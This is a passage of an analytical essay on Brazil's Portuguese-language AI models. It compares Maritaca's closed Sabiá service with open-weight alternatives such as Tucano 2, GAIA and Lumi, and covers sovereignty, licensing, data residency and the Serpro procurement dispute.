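*Tucano 2 Cool*, a March 2026 paper by researchers based mainly at the University of Bonn, makes the most direct criticism. It says that developers have released few fully open Portuguese models, and that most of the best ones are closed or come with little information about their data, training and evaluation. It cites the Sabiá-3 report as one example. The paper argues that this holds back independent research and makes it harder for others to improve the models.

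Their other two examples, GAIA and Jurema, both have public weights. GAIA's developers have not published its training logs or the detailed make-up of its data. Jurema, a legal model, has a permissive licence but no paper explaining its training. Releasing the weights of Sabiá-3 alone would therefore not resolve this complaint. Maritaca withholds more than the makers of GAIA and Jurema do, but keeping training data private is common among Brazilian developers.

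Maritaca's own researchers concede part of the point. *PoETa v2*, a November 2025 paper, calls the published details of how Maritaca made Sabiá-2 and Sabiá-3 "limited", and four of its five authors list Maritaca as an affiliation.

The same paper contains a good example of what the missing details prevent. Its authors wanted to compare each model's score with the computation that went into training it. Leaving out one very small term, their estimate is:

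computation ≈ 72 × layers × width² × training tokens

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning it uses 4,096 numbers to represent each token. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, which gives about 3.87 × 10²² calculations. Maritaca's Portuguese training raises the total for Sabiá-7B to 3.90 × 10²². Outsiders cannot make this estimate for Sabiá-3 because Maritaca has not published its number of layers, its width or the number of tokens it was trained on.

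Because the team had both Sabiá-7B and its base model, it could also break down the gain from Portuguese training by subject. Sabiá-7B gained 19.4 points on tasks about Brazil, 16.0 on common sense and 7.5 on general knowledge. It gained exactly 19.15 points in both mathematics and programming, and the match may be a typing error. If both figures are right, they complicate Maritaca's 2023 conclusion that the extra training had mainly taught the model facts about Brazil.

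### What Tucano 2 publishes instead

The Bonn team released ten Tucano 2 language models: four base models, three that follow instructions and three that reason step by step. It also published about 320 billion tokens of Portuguese training text, another 9.3 billion that AI models wrote to fill gaps, and the examples used in later training. The programs that filtered the data are public too, as are the training code and logs. Another group can therefore remove one kind of text, repeat the training and see what changes.

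The University of Bonn (2026) puts the budget of the whole project, which also produced Hindi and Bengali models, at €10,000. That figure can hardly include salaries or the full cost of the university's computing cluster, but it shows that publishing everything need not be expensive at this scale.

However, the largest Tucano 2 model has only 3.7 billion parameters, while Maritaca's largest training runs involve around a trillion. Lessons from small models don't always carry over to larger ones, as the Curió results showed. The Bonn researchers also advise against using Tucano 2 in high-stakes work without further safeguards and testing.

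Even Tucano 2 isn't fully open. The team made its largest base model by continuing the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, according to *Tucano2-qwen-3.7B-Base* (2026), a page from the hosting company Featherless. Outsiders can repeat the Portuguese training but not Alibaba's far larger initial training, because only Qwen's weights are open. Judging by the models' names, only the 0.6-billion-parameter version does not start from Qwen.

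Maritaca's chief executive, Nogueira, also sees the value of publishing a model's full training code and data. In his proposed public programme to train Brazilian models, he encourages new teams to start from the fully open OLMo 3. But he would let companies like Maritaca keep their own code and data private, so the new teams would depend on foreign researchers to publish theirs.

### The case for a closed Brazilian service

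Nogueira bases his argument about sovereignty on how much the state already relies on foreign models. A 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice lets courts use language models to draft documents, and São Paulo's state court has a tool that runs on OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. He fears that a foreign leader could threaten to cut off access during a political dispute, and he argues that Brazil could negotiate better if it had its own models, even weaker ones.

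Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reports that authorities in seven Latin American countries, including Brazil, have already had difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This supports Nogueira's warning about dependence. It is weaker evidence for buying Sabiá, since Maritaca has not shown that any of its models could replace Mythos.

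On this view, a Brazilian company can benefit the country without releasing its weights, because it still provides a supplier under Brazilian law, people who know how to train models, and a product that is accurate about Brazil. The best evidence of that accuracy is Sabiá-4's large lead over Qwen3 in recognising federal laws.

Maritaca has also answered one objection to its service, that customers' data may leave Brazil. Maritaca AI's *Inference 100% in Brazil* announces that any customer can now have requests processed in São Paulo by adding "br-sp" to the model's name. Previously this required a special contract. The company aims the option at hospitals, public bodies and others whose data must stay in the country, and charges 30% more for it. For a hospital summarizing 10,000 medical records of 3,000 tokens each, with 300 tokens per summary, Sabiá-4 would cost 210 reais at the standard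 price and 273 reais in São Paulo. The announcement covers three models in the Sabiá-4 family but not S5, which may simply be newer.

Maritaca offers data residency, a guarantee about where a company processes and keeps data. The guarantee does not cover who controls the machines. Maritaca refers to "infrastructure in Brazil (São Paulo region)" without naming the owner, and the large American cloud companies have data centres there. A foreign government might still be able to put pressure on the owner.

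Customers also remain dependent on Maritaca. A Brazilian company is less likely than an American one to cut off Brazilian courts on a foreign president's orders, but it can go bankrupt, raise its prices or accept a foreign buyer. If any of these happened, customers would have no copy of the model to run themselves.

### The case for models that users can download

A hospital that downloads a model can run it offline and keep using it after the developer closes. The hospital can also train the model further on its own records, which Maritaca's service does not allow.

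The best-documented Brazilian example is GAIA, which the Federal University of Goiás developed with Google DeepMind, the Brazilian AI association ABRIA and the startups Nama and Amadeus AI. According to Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model*, the team trained Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B on about 13 billion tokens, mostly Portuguese text. GAIA's Hugging Face page, CEIA-UFG's *Gemma 3 Gaia PT BR 4b it*, confirms that the team started from Gemma 3 4B.

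The team then needed GAIA to follow instructions, an ability that continued pretraining tends to damage. Google had published two versions of Gemma, a base model and one that it had trained to follow instructions. The team could use the difference between them:

GAIA = Gemma base after Portuguese training + (Gemma instruction model − original Gemma base)

The team added the weight changes from Google's instruction training to the new model, so it didn't have to repeat that training. Nobody outside Maritaca could try this on Sabiá-4, because the method requires access to the weights.

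GAIA is small enough to run on a good consumer graphics card, since its 4.3 billion parameters take up about 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. The court that audits municipal spending in Goiás is trying GAIA in a tool for working with documents, and the state's audit court plans to test it for summaries. The municipal court's technology manager says GAIA's answers explain the context of a question in more detail than the original Gemma's. That is one user's impression in Google's own announcement, so it doesn't show that GAIA is good enough for an auditor to rely on.

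The same university centre launched Lumi on 28 October 2026. Jornal 24 Horas' *Lumi* (2026) describes it as an open-source model with 4 billion parameters. Arlindo Galvão, the centre's director of open innovation, says many Brazilian companies depend on foreign products that do not always suit the local market, and that Lumi should let them innovate with more autonomy. The article adds that companies could use the model without sharing sensitive information or paying for services priced in foreign currency. It does not name Lumi's licence or base model, so the university may have started from Gemma again, used another company's model or trained Lumi from scratch. Until the university publishes those details, "open source" could mean anything from downloadable weights to everything needed to reproduce the model. The article says Lumi "will be" on Hugging Face, but there is no clear sign yet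 that the weights are there.

Downloadable models can be large. AI-Radar's *The Rio-3.5-Open-397B Model* reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government has released a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The model's name indicates that it has 397 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up nearly 800 gigabytes. A small town could download the model but would struggle to run it, while a public body with a large data centre could run it for others.

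A government could also run Qwen3 235B without involving the Brazilian developer, since the model has a permissive licence and came close to Sabiá-4 on most of Maritaca's tests. Nogueira mainly objects that open-weight models are worse than the best closed ones and that companies will eventually stop publishing them. The Bonn team is much more optimistic, citing reports that DeepSeek's models matched or beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on several reasoning and programming tests.

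Nogueira has the better evidence on quality, because he relies partly on tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while developers' own figures tend to overstate how good their models are. His account of the trend is less solid. He writes that the centre found the gap widening, but according to the caption under its chart, the gap has held steady.

If companies did stop publishing weights, users would keep the models they had already downloaded and would miss only the improvements. Maritaca would also be in trouble, since it starts each generation from somebody else's published weights. This is why Nogueira wants Brazil to learn to train models from scratch. He proposes an 18-month competition costing 266 million reais, starting with 20 teams and ending with three. The top two would get priority in federal contracts. Maritaca would be an obvious candidate and stands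 to gain from the plan, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Who controls what

| Option | Base model | Who has the weights | Who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | Not disclosed | Maritaca | Maritaca, on infrastructure whose owner it does not name |
| GAIA | Google's Gemma 3 | Anyone who downloads them | The user, or a company the user chooses |
| Lumi | Not disclosed | Anyone, once the university publishes them | The user, or a company the user chooses |
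| Tucano 2, 3.7B | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Anyone who downloads them | The user, or a company the user chooses |

Downloadable weights can come with restrictions on their use. Featherless' *Gemma-3-Gaia-PT-BR-4b-it* (2025) lists GAIA's licence as Gemma, which means Google's terms of use, while Tucano 2's largest base model is licensed under Apache 2.0. A court running GAIA on its own computer would have a copy that Google cannot delete, but Google's terms would still govern how the court may use it.

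All of these options still depend on foreign chips. The GAIA team used Nvidia's H100s, Maritaca trained Sabiá-3 on Google's processors, and Nogueira bases his cost estimates for newer models on Nvidia's B200s. This dependence is less immediate than dependence on an API, because the chips Brazil already has would keep working if a supplier refused to sell more. But such a refusal would stop Brazil from expanding or replacing its computers.

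The government is trying to reduce the problem with a national supercomputer. *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) says the government wants one of the world's ten most powerful AI machines, located in Brazil and not dependent on any single supplier. In *Supercomputador fortalece soberania brasileira em IA* (Strickland and Borges, 2026), the technology executive Rafael Franco welcomes the machine as a national alternative to foreign computing services. He adds that Brazil will still need chips, software and models from abroad, and that a Brazilian model will not automatically be safer or better.

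### What the government asks for

Brazil's AI plan, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, supports both Portuguese models and open source. *Brazil Debates the Future of Portuguese-Language Artificial Intelligence at Seminar*, from the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC), identifies developing Portuguese language models as the plan's Action 7 and "international cooperation and open source" as Action 18. The plan also lists MariTalk among AI initiatives, describing it as a chatbot in Portuguese and Spanish for Latin America. MariTalk is a closed service, but it could evidently still count as a Brazilian initiative.

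In the October 2025 conference paper *Large Language Models and Free-Software Principles*, Tiago de Melo, a researcher at Amazonas State University, recommends state-owned computing clusters and purchasing rules that recognise only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A purchasing rule of this kind would exclude Sabiá-4, as well as GAIA, because of Google's terms, and Sabiá-7B, because of its research-only licence. It could admit Jurema, whose licence is permissive but whose training remains largely undocumented. The rule would therefore do more for buyers who want freedom to use a model than for researchers who want to reproduce one.

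The federal government's largest attempt to buy sovereign AI has relied on a contract. Serpro, the state-owned company that runs many federal computer systems, held a competition for a private partner to develop a national AI platform. MeetKai Brasil won and signed the contract in July 2026. An American company, MeetKai Inc., owns just under half of MeetKai Brasil. According to *MeetKai contesta suspensão de IA soberana e destaca transferência de tecnologia* (Queiroz, 2026), MeetKai promised Serpro rights to key technology and an irrevocable, royalty-free licence, so that Serpro could keep using and developing the technology after the partnership ended.

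An arrangement like this could protect a buyer without making any weights public. It would also fit Maritaca's commercial interests better than open weights, since competitors would get nothing. But Maritaca does not offer such a licence for S5.

The Serpro deal also shows how hard such promises are to check. The Federal Audit Court suspended the contract on 30 September, after the losing bidder, WideLabs, questioned whether MeetKai had the technical experience it claimed. The court has not reached a final decision. MeetKai says it has already transferred source code, but Queiroz notes that the documents do not establish how much Serpro has received.

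### How often Maritaca's choice comes up

Maritaca has taken part in the argument about what counts as Brazilian AI. WideLabs sells a model called Amazônia IA, which the science minister once described as the first genuinely Brazilian AI product. In August 2024, Nogueira publicly questioned WideLabs' chief executive during a LinkedIn discussion about the model's "DNA", according to Queiroz's *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro, mas usa parceria com Oracle*. WideLabs later told Folha that it had adapted existing models, but did not say which large model it started from.

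Nogueira says openly that Maritaca adapts other groups' weights, but the company tells buyers no more about whose weights they are than WideLabs told Folha.

The decision to keep Sabiá closed receives much less attention. The AI plan's entry on MariTalk does not discuss access to its weights. De Melo cites the first Sabiá paper, but his abstract leaves Sabiá out of its examples of national initiatives, which are SoberanIA, GPT-BR and SerproLLM. Queiroz mentions Maritaca as a competitor of WideLabs. The Bonn researchers come closest to criticising the decision, and they cite Sabiá-3 alongside two models that anyone can download. There is no sign that Maritaca's choice has influenced the government's policy on open models.
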